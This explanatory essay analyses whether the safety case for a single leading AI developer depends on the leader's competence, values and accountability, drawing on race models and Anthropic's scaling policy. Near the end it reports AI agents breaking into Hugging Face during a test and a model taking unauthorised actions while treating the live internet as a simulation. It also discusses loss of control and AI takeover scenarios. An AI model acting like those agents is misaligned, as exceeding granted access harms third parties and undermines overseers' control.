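# How the Safety Argument for a Single AI Leader Depends on Who Leads

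## What is the argument for a single AI leader, and who could lead?

The single-leader argument holds that the transition to very powerful artificial intelligence will be safer if one actor, such as a company or government, is far enough ahead to slow down without losing first place. Opponents prefer, or at least accept, a world in which several developers stay close together and keep one another in check. Writers call a world with one decisive leader unipolar and a world with several close competitors multipolar.

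Most advocates have a particular leader in mind, usually the United States or a group of democracies. That makes it hard to tell how much of the argument's appeal comes from the size of the lead and how much from who holds it.

### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can automate most of the tasks people perform. Artificial superintelligence is AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain or, on stronger definitions, surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) use the terms in roughly this way in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, their survey of what experts expect from the technology.

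Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. An aligned system can still do great harm if the people who set its goals want harmful things. Loss of control is a different failure, in which AI systems act against the intentions of those who run them, in ways people cannot reverse. The single-leader argument mainly concerns loss of control. However, a leader that avoids it has powerful AI that follows orders. This makes possible a power grab, in which a person or small group uses AI to take power illegitimately.

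A lead is the time by which the first actor is ahead of the second in AI capability. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note whose author holds its conclusions only weakly, defines a decisive strategic advantage, which is much more than a lead, as enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely. Such an advantage might result in what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "singleton". Amadori and colleagues quote his definition, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. That agency could be a dictator, an elected world government or an AI system.

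In the usual account, a lead of months could grow into domination through AI that does AI research. Once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the project with the best systems improves fastest, so a small lead widens by itself. The leader then turns its systems to weapons, cyberattack and industrial production. Forethought considers this outcome plausible but says it depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts and how far the leading project can manage without outside suppliers.

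Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, express part of this in an inequality. Let L be the lag between the first project and the second, A the time the first needs to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rival, and D the time the second needs to prepare a defence. The first ends up alone if

A < L + D.

A unipolar outcome is almost certain in their model when the average lag is 60 units of time, the attack time is 6 and the defence time is 3. The probability falls to about 0.3 percent when the lag is 15 and the attack time is 30, with the same defence time. These numbers are illustrative, and the competitors in the model are AI systems that seek power for themselves. Still, the inequality implies that the strategic value of a given lead depends on how long attacks and defences take. A three-month lead may be decisive if attacks take days to prepare, but of little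 use if they take years and defences are quick.

### The argument in four steps

Stripped of any particular leader, the argument runs as follows:

1. Several developers are close together. Each fears that a rival will overtake it if it spends months on testing, so each cuts safety work to keep up.
2. One developer gains a large lead. It can now slow down and still be first, and the pressure to cut safety work eases.
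3. The leader spends its lead on safety. It tests its systems, works on alignment and holds back whatever it cannot yet control.
4. The leader then uses its more capable AI to stay ahead of reckless projects, or to prevent them.

If all four steps hold, the transition is safer with a clear leader than with a close race.

In policy writing, the argument is usually more modest. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the US lead over China to allow more time to manage risks and to strengthen the US position in international negotiations. It also recommends work on verification technology, so that countries that distrust each other could check compliance with an agreement. In this version, the lead is partly a source of bargaining power, and the fourth step of the argument is a treaty.

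Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* contains a stronger version, which Amadori and colleagues quote. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to get so far ahead that China can see it will lose, and only then offer a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere with China and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on the spread of the technology in return. The possibility of force would back the offer. Amadori and colleagues point out that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could shut down every other AI programme by threat or military attack.

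Rivals can reason the same way, and they may act before they receive the offer. Forethought warns that if countries outside the leading project expect it to become a world government, they might steal its models, take shortcuts on safety or launch strikes. Preventive action is sabotage, coercion or attack meant to stop a rival before it becomes too strong, and both a leader and its pursuers can resort to it.

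### Four candidate leaders

A **safety-focused company** is a developer that says it puts safe development ahead of growth or speed. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever founded with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only goal and only product. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is another example. According to press coverage cited by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic predicted in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. If such a company led, it would need to resist its own investors and customers to slow down, and it would need to know what to do with the time.

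A **democratic government** could run its own AGI project, take over a private one or direct several companies at once. Forethought prefers a government to a company because corporate governance was neither designed nor tested for controlling political power, whereas democracy is the best method people have tried. Others argue for democracies mainly because of who would lead instead. Anthropic states that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment" and fears that an authoritarian lead would bring automated repression at scale. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this position because it competes with Chinese developers. That doesn't refute its argument, but it is a reason to consider arguments from outside the industry too. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue in *The Compute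 Coalition* that AI infrastructure will shape the balance of power and that democracies have only a narrow window in which to pull ahead.

An **international body** would be a project that several governments own and steer together. Membership could be open to every country or only to democracies. Forethought favours a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes and a temporary charter, modelled on Intelsat, the satellite consortium whose members agreed to renegotiate its terms after some years. Such a coalition could contain the whole supply chain for advanced chips, so outsiders would find it hard to pressure it, and its first project might in effect become a world government. No international body trains leading AI models today.

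The fourth candidate is an **authoritarian state**, where neither voters nor courts can remove the rulers. In practice, writers on the subject mean China. Advocates of a single leader generally treat a lead by such a state as the outcome to prevent, and even those who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate the world do not assume that democracies will win. Yet an authoritarian state with a two-year lead would have as much time to spare as a democracy with the same lead. If it is a worse leader, the reason must be what it would do with that time and with the AI it built.

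### Three layers of leadership

The four types overlap because "who leads" can mean who builds the system, who can command the builder, or whose instructions the model follows.

Companies currently build AI, but often on computers they don't own. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns the computing power it uses. Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world total, and Epoch AI puts Google's share at roughly a quarter. A developer that uses another company's computers needs the owner's cooperation to pause or to race, though owning a data centre does not by itself make a company the leader in AI.

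A national government starts with far more physical force than any company on its territory. Forethought points out that the government can monitor a company and seize control, or threaten to, once the company's growing power becomes obvious. For this reason, Forethought thinks a company is the least likely of the possible builders to end up ruling the world. It also expects that the relevant government would step in, probably in haste and without foreign partners. A company's lead is therefore partly its government's lead, and anyone who argues for a safety-focused company as leader has to explain what happens once the government steps in.

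An actor can officially lead an AI project and control its building and staff without controlling whom the model obeys. Developers train a model to follow a written constitution or specification, and someone has to decide what that document contains and who may change it. Forethought expects a project's governing board to keep the final say by default. In a private company, the final say might instead rest with the chief executive, who could outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once AGI exists. A government might take over a company and find that the model still follows the company's specification. Officials might also gain authority over the specification without telling the legislature.

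### Who is ahead in December 2026

No actor has the kind of lead that the argument requires, at least not in public. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines ten evaluations into an Intelligence Index, and Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported the top scores on October 23:

| Model | Developer | Country | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | US | 58 |
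| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | China | 55 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | US | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | US | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | US | 53 |

Three American companies and one Chinese company scored within five points of each other. For scale, the median among models comparable to Kimi was 27, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Newer releases have since advanced the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a related index that allows comparison over time and found Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in first place on December 3. It focused on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify them. The best of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the level the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days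 behind.

The figure of 93 days also implies that the first company leads the second by about three months at most on this measure, because the second company's best model scores at least as high as Kimi. However, benchmark scores may miss abilities that matter strategically, and, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Other estimates are somewhat larger. Epoch AI's capability index shows an average lag of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026, and Brookings puts China's top models several months or more behind American ones. None of this gives much support to the pitch deck's prediction of an uncatchable lead.

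Computing power is much more unevenly distributed. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has a capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They based this on satellite images of its cooling equipment and estimates of Huawei's chip sales. The site has around 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, and they expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

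American export controls explain much of the difference. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Smuggling makes up for some of the shortfall. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips provided roughly a third of China's total computing power at the end of 2025.

The United States has about seven times China's share of the hardware, but its lead in published models is only some months. The hardware may yet produce a longer lead, particularly if AI research comes to depend more on running large numbers of AI systems. But several competing American companies would share that lead, and the pressure described in the first step of the argument would remain among them unless one pulled far ahead or the government brought them together.

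### Any leader, or only some?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a thought experiment against unipolar outcomes. Suppose one AGI in ten is aligned with human values. If a single system defeats all the others, humanity has a one-in-ten chance of a good result. If many systems survive, a tenth of them are aligned, which may be enough to protect humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hold this conclusion tentatively, since long wars among many AI systems could kill human bystanders.

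This reasoning is about competing machines, but it partly applies to companies and states. How a world with a single leader turns out depends heavily on that leader's character. If every plausible winner would use its lead for safety, their relative odds of winning do not matter. If only some would, the case for a single leader depends on the chance that one of those comes first, and on how bad the others would be.

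The candidates seem most likely to differ in competence, values and accountability. Competence is a leader's ability to recognise dangerous systems, work carefully and act on bad news. A leader's values determine what it would use controlled AI for and whose interests it would consider. Accountability is how far others can inspect, correct or remove the leader. Is the transition safer under any leader with a large enough lead, or only under one that is competent and accountable and has good values?

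## Which steps of the argument depend on who leads?

The single-leader argument contains claims about the race and claims about the project that wins it. The number of competing projects and the size of the leader's lead should matter in much the same way whether the leader is a company, a democracy or a dictatorship. What the winner does next depends on its competence, values and accountability. The argument's four steps can be split into eight smaller ones, of which three hold for nearly any leader and five depend on who leads.

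| Step | Holds for nearly any leader? | Competence | Values | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer projects race | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Fewer projects could each build a dangerous system | Yes | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| The leader has time to slow down | Yes | Knows that it is ahead | Not needed | Not needed |
| The leader sees the danger | No | Recognises dangerous systems | Has no wish to ignore them | Others can raise the alarm |
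| The leader wants to spend its lead on safety | No | Matters little | Counts harm to others as well as itself | Others can demand a slowdown |
| The leader can judge safety evidence | No | Tells real safety from apparent safety | Accepts unwelcome results | Independent testers check the work |
| The leader restrains itself afterwards | No | Matters little | Does not want to dominate | Others can block or remove it |
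| Others tolerate the leader | No | Rivals trust its safety work | Rivals can live with its aims | Rivals can check its promises |

Accountability appears in each of the last five rows because it can partly make up for the other two qualities. A leader that doesn't want to slow down may still do so if a court or board can force it to. But outsiders can enforce only what they can check, so accountability is a poor substitute for competence when nobody outside the project understands its systems.

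### Fewer racers and fewer draws

In most formal models, adding competitors makes a race more dangerous even if they are all alike. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. They attribute the danger to how firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, so splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources away from safety.

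Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative numbers for the effect. Three identical labs develop AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an input from a published scenario, so the comparison matters more than the level. The labs hurry because each wants to win the prize and each counts only its own share of the hazard it adds.

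A lab with no competitors would face neither force, so by the same logic it should choose something close to the slow path even if it cared only about its own stake. But a slight lead is not enough. When one of the three labs adopts the slow pace alone, the others slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than the full benefit.

In an essay on merging western AGI projects into one, Davidson and Hadshar agree that a merger would reduce racing but doubt that it would do so by much. Teams inside a single project can race each other, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. Competition also gives developers reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research. A single western project might also prompt China to speed up, so the race might be no less intense even with fewer racers.

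Advocates of a single project have another argument, based on the number of projects, that applies even if nobody hurries. It treats each attempt to build AGI as a draw from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems. If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of drawing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one of five projects does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. If one such system is enough for catastrophe, humanity should draw as few times as it can.

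The calculation assumes that every draw has the same quality, but quality varies between leaders. A single careless project with a 30 percent chance of failure is more dangerous than five careful ones at 5 percent each. The five would need a failure chance of about 7 percent each to be as dangerous. The urn argument therefore supports preferring one project to several of the same quality, but not preferring one careless project to several careful ones.

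It also matters whether one misaligned system is enough to ruin everything. Suppose each project has a 40 percent chance of building a misaligned system. A single project has a 60 percent chance of success. With five projects, the chance of a good outcome is about 8 percent if one misaligned system ruins everything, but about 99 percent if one aligned system can protect everyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's preference for many systems relies on something like the second assumption. People who use the urn argument think attack is easier than defence, because humans die easily and an AI system could extort the people it needed. Both views may be right at different times. While AI systems are fairly weak, a project that solves alignment could share its method or show others that the problem is solvable. That would help much less once a single misaligned system could design a weapon capable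 of killing everyone.

Even a single project takes repeated risks, because it trains one system after another and each more capable system is a new risk. The leader decides how often to train a new system and how carefully to inspect each one before building the next. Reducing the number of projects therefore reduces the number of risks taken in parallel, whoever leads, but the total number depends on the leader's restraint.

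### The race model behind the argument

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the clearest account of how a lead lets a team take more precautions, and later models still build on it. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

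A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad it is for the team if a rival wins. The team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between them. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. Its best expected payoff from doing so is therefore just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

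s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The highest safety level the leader can sustain is therefore its capability gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. This matches Armstrong and colleagues' result for teams with public information.

With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.5, which means an even chance of disaster. The follower expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from staying behind, and it would have to cut its own safety below 0.2 to win, so it has no reason to try. Halving enmity to 0.3 would allow the leader a safety level of 1, as would doubling the gap to 0.6.

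The same trade-off appears with more teams. When capabilities vary between 0 and μ, and μ is no larger than the enmity e, the average probability of disaster among n teams is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)). Suppose μ is 0.4 and enmity is at its maximum of 1. Five teams then face a 93 percent chance of disaster. Removing three teams lowers it to 87 percent, as does halving the enmity among all five.

In the two-team derivation, only the follower's enmity matters. How safe a leader can be depends on how bad its rival expects losing to that particular leader to be. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, e, but the algebra doesn't require this. A leader its rival finds tolerable needs a smaller lead than one its rival dreads. So even the time available for safety depends partly on who leads, though any leader can get the same time with a large enough lead.

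The capability gap helps only if the teams know about it. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level however far apart they are. In this model, this ignorance makes the race safer on average, but a team that is far ahead can't act on its lead because it doesn't know it has one.

### A leader that misjudges the risk

Once the gap is at least as large as e, the leader in this model always chooses full safety. This is weaker support than it looks for the view that any clear leader would be careful, because the result follows from what the teams are assumed to know and want. Each team knows exactly how likely a given level of precaution is to fail, and each dreads disaster equally, so the model leaves out differences between leaders in these respects. The only drawback of precautions for the leader is the chance of being overtaken, which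 a large lead removes. The model therefore shows that a lead removes one obstacle to safety, but it includes no other obstacles.

Suppose full precautions reduce the value of success from 1 to 0.9, perhaps because they delay revenue or military benefits, and disaster is worth 0. A leader that understands the risk still takes full precautions, because taking none leads to certain disaster. Now suppose the leader wrongly believes that the chance of disaster without precautions is only 5 percent. It expects 0.95 from skipping them and 0.9 from taking them, so it skips them and causes the disaster. No lead is long enough to prevent this, because the leader isn't skipping precautions to stay ahead of anyone.

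A leader can also see the danger but misread its own test results. If it believes it has reached a safety level of 1 when a quarter of its precautions don't work, the true level is 0.75 and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. This leader has enough time and wants to use it well, but it lacks the ability to judge safety evidence. A longer lead will help only if it uses the extra months to discover its mistake.

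The leader also needs a longer lead if the follower underestimates the risks. A gap of 0.3 and enmity of 0.3 allowed full safety, but if the follower thinks every risk is only 80 percent of its true size, cutting corners seems less dangerous to it, and the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.75. If the follower thinks the risks are half their true size, that level falls to 0.3. At that point the leader is protected only because the follower has no precautions left to drop.

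Races may also favour careless leaders. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams differ only in capability, so the most capable team wins. If teams also differed in how much they cared about safety, a team with a capability of 0.6 and a safety level of 0.1 would beat one with a capability of 1 and a safety level of 0.8, because capability minus safety is 0.5 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The winner of a close race would then probably be less careful than the average competitor, which is a problem for an argument that relies on the winner becoming careful afterwards. Pressure can also make careful people less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, and that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder to debate such choices publicly.

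### Models in which actors differ

Several recent models let actors differ in how they see risk, or at least show where such differences would matter. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two states that could each deploy AGI first. In the basic version, a catastrophe harms both states equally, whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out when a state compares moving first with moving second. Fear of a catastrophe therefore does not make either state wait, however severe it would be.

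Tan then lets each state believe that its own system is more likely to be safe. Call the value of AGI V, the cost of deploying it I, the damage from a catastrophe D, and the perceived probabilities of a safe outcome π_self and π_rival. If the winner takes everything, the gain from going first is

π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival).

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the more an actor fears disaster, the more eager it is to deploy before a rival it considers reckless. Suppose deployment costs 1, a catastrophe causes a loss of 10, and an actor gives its own system a 50 percent chance of being safe. If it gives its rival's system the same chance, it deploys once AGI is worth 2. If it gives the rival's system 45 percent, that threshold halves to 1.

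Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each may sincerely believe that their own company is the safest, but at most one can be right. An actor's confidence in its own safety work is therefore weak evidence that it should lead. However, the trap depends on a rival that will deploy soon if the actor waits. An actor with a long lead doesn't face that threat and can avoid the trap if it realizes this.

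Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion about fear. In their model, a state that races towards superintelligence accepts a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, while a state that pauses gives up speed but still has some chance of winning safely. Because pausing can reduce the danger, both states pause if they fear losing control enough. They disagree with Tan largely about whether one state's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely or merely lets the other state cause it.

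Roussel and colleagues also describe "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Under their formulas, this can happen across a wide range of catastrophe severities. Severity here is 0 if a catastrophe is no worse than defeat, and 1 if it is as bad as a safe victory is good. With a capability gap of 0.3, a winner-take-all prize and moderate uncertainty about the technology, the frontrunner pauses once severity exceeds about 0.15, even if its rival keeps racing. The laggard joins the pause only above about 1.9.

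The model assumes that catastrophe is equally bad for both states and leaves differing beliefs to future work, but its thresholds suggest what would happen if the states differed. At this gap, a frontrunner that thinks disaster is no worse than defeat would race. At a gap of 0.35, even that frontrunner would pause. A longer lead can therefore make up for a leader's indifference between disaster and defeat, at least where the only downside of pausing is a greater chance of losing.

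Pausing usually has other drawbacks, and *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes one of them, forgone profit. Developing the technology further raises a firm's profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends all profits. Even a monopolist whose rival has made no progress keeps going until the risk outweighs the gain. If another month of development would raise its profits by 2 percent, the monopolist continues as long as the chance of disaster that month is below 2 percent. It stops earlier than firms in a close race tend to, but it considers only its own profits. A leader that also counted the people who would die in a disaster would stop sooner.

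The pattern recurs when a firm can stop and start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes equilibria in which the leading firm races past the level that current safety work can support, by a distance it chooses, and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they took social losses into account. In both models, a lead gives a company or government the option to wait, but the leader's values determine how much danger it accepts before waiting.

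Some differences between actors may matter less. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simple race game. Their position in the race and the history of play predicted unsafe choices, but their measured appetite for risk was not a significant predictor once the analysis accounted for those factors. This supports the structural half of the single-leader argument, since it suggests that ordinary people choose unsafe development under competitive pressure. However, the analyses were exploratory, and an appetite for risk is different from a false belief about how large the risk is. The finding is also worrying for any leader, because the actors most tempted to be unsafe are the ones behind.

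### Restraint and tolerance after the race

Race models generally end when somebody wins. Armstrong and colleagues' model uses a single number, e, to represent everything a victorious rival might do with its AI, and fixes that number before the race begins. A winner that shares its technology and one that abolishes elections differ only in their value of e. We can therefore learn little from these models about whether a leader restrains itself once it has no competitors left to fear.

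Becoming the sole leader may itself erode an organisation's competence and values. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay in favour of several centres of AI development, argues that a single organisation usually puts less effort into red-teaming, or attacking its own systems to find flaws, than a whole ecosystem would. Many flaws in released models have come to light only after large numbers of outsiders used them. A sole leader would lose some of that scrutiny just as its systems became better at deception. The essay also predicts a struggle for control inside any organisation with so much power, which ruthless people would often win. Both claims are plausible but unproven. If they are right, a leader chosen for its present competence and values could lose them after taking the lead.

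Politics can have a similar effect. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if a country merges its AI projects to beat a rival, its leaders may find it harder to slow down at the crucial moment, because they have justified the whole effort as a race. The country would have a longer lead but be less willing to use it to slow down. Davidson and Hadshar also think checks on a single project would be easier to undo than competition, because rival projects limit each other whether they want to or not, while a single project follows its charter only as long as someone can force it to.

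Other actors have to decide how to respond before they know what the leader will do. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that each suspect their rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes, even when both are willing to stop, because neither can see the other's intentions. A leader with a long lead can withstand some distrust because rivals can't catch up, but distrust also increases enmity, which means the leader needs a longer lead, and a frightened rival may attack instead of trying to catch up.

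## Would a safety-focused company spend its lead on safety?

A safety-focused company looks promising on several of the steps that depend on who leads. Its researchers work with the most capable models, so they can study failures that few outsiders could reproduce. Many of its staff took the job because they worry about losing control of AI. When it adopts a precaution and stays in business, it shows competitors and regulators that the precaution is affordable.

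A safety-focused company can attract people like the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, Going to Anthropic* (2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, yet he took a job at Anthropic helping to shape the character of the Claude models. Few employers in any industry could recruit someone with that view of their product. But his decision to join is an odd endorsement of the company as a leader, since he thinks its work may end in disaster.

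Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the company's influence on its competitors a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies usually take more interest in the practice after a few such messages. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that it could set an example from second place.

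OpenAI once offered a different way for a careful company to gain a lead. In its 2018 charter, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. If rivals kept such promises, the leader could take its time without fear of being overtaken. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was value-aligned and close enough. Anthropic might seem an obvious candidate for this help, but *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as still bitter rivals.

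### From a pledge to pause to a conditional promise

Anthropic, a safety-focused company, has changed the promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain capability level, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. The company later summarised this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". In effect, it had promised to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did.

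The policy changed some behaviour. Anthropic switched on stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, and Anthropic (2026) says the policy prompted it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, which is some of the best evidence that a safety-focused company can set norms.

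On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Anthropic said that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that even a long laboratory trial on biological risks was inconclusive. It also said that American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable states not currently achievable.

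Anthropic also reasoned that if one company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Much the same worry motivates the single-leader argument.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old pledge distorted the company's judgement. Staff knew that declaring a model to be over the policy's threshold could force a very damaging pause, so they felt enormous pressure to find that it was not. Karnofsky does not think they made unreasonable calls, but the strict promise to act on danger still gave the company a motive to overlook it.

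Karnofsky also doubts that a policy like this would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own. He says such a pause was never a core goal of these policies. Still, he thought it was not totally implausible that a few developers "far ahead of all others" could slow AI development by some amount, which is the case the single-leader argument is about.

Critics say Anthropic broke a promise. One commenter under Karnofsky's post reported that Anthropic employees had said on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. The commenter had also warned them that protection against state-backed hackers was unachievable, and recalled that they broadly dismissed the warning. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for making the commitment seem binding, but says the policy always allowed revisions. The complaint about security is arguably more serious for a prospective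 leader, because it suggests that a company full of experts misjudged what it could do.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that Anthropic would not follow in practice, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The new version relies more on public goals than on threats to stop work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes Anthropic's goal of building an internal system that finds weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic met this goal on October 6, 2026, almost three months early. That is a sign of competence, although the company chose the goal and graded the result itself.

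### What Anthropic promises when it is ahead

Appendix A of Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, 2026, contains three promises about competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI now does much of the research.

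| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
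| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| At least one close competitor cannot make a strong safety argument | Nothing specific, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row is not in the appendix. It follows from the gap between the other rows and from a general statement that Anthropic might pause in cases the appendix does not cover.

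The policy in the first row applies the single-leader argument to a company. Anthropic promises to use its whole lead for safety work if it has to, which is more than most advocates of the argument ask of a leader. But the promise lasts only as long as the lead. If Anthropic were three months ahead and needed six months of safety work, it could pause for three months and then resume racing with half the work unfinished.

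Anthropic also decides whether the conditions hold. It needs "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but competitors keep their best models private. The executives who would have to enforce a delay can also propose changes to the policy, subject to the board's approval. Anthropic revised the policy four times in the four and a half months after version 3.0. Karnofsky describes the appendix as a signal of intentions with fairly small benefits and drawbacks, rather than a solution to the coordination problem.

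The first half of the condition may already be close to true. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic said it had met the automated research threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold, though it was uncertain. The second half of the condition looks false, because Amodei writes that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic therefore seems to be in the fourth row, where it has promised the least.

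If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and goes ahead partly because other developers would do so anyway, it must still publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to seek regulation. If that reasoning plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August in response, Nolan reports. Heath (2026) adds in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum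 grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The company found that the model had kept treating its environment as a simulation despite evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April.

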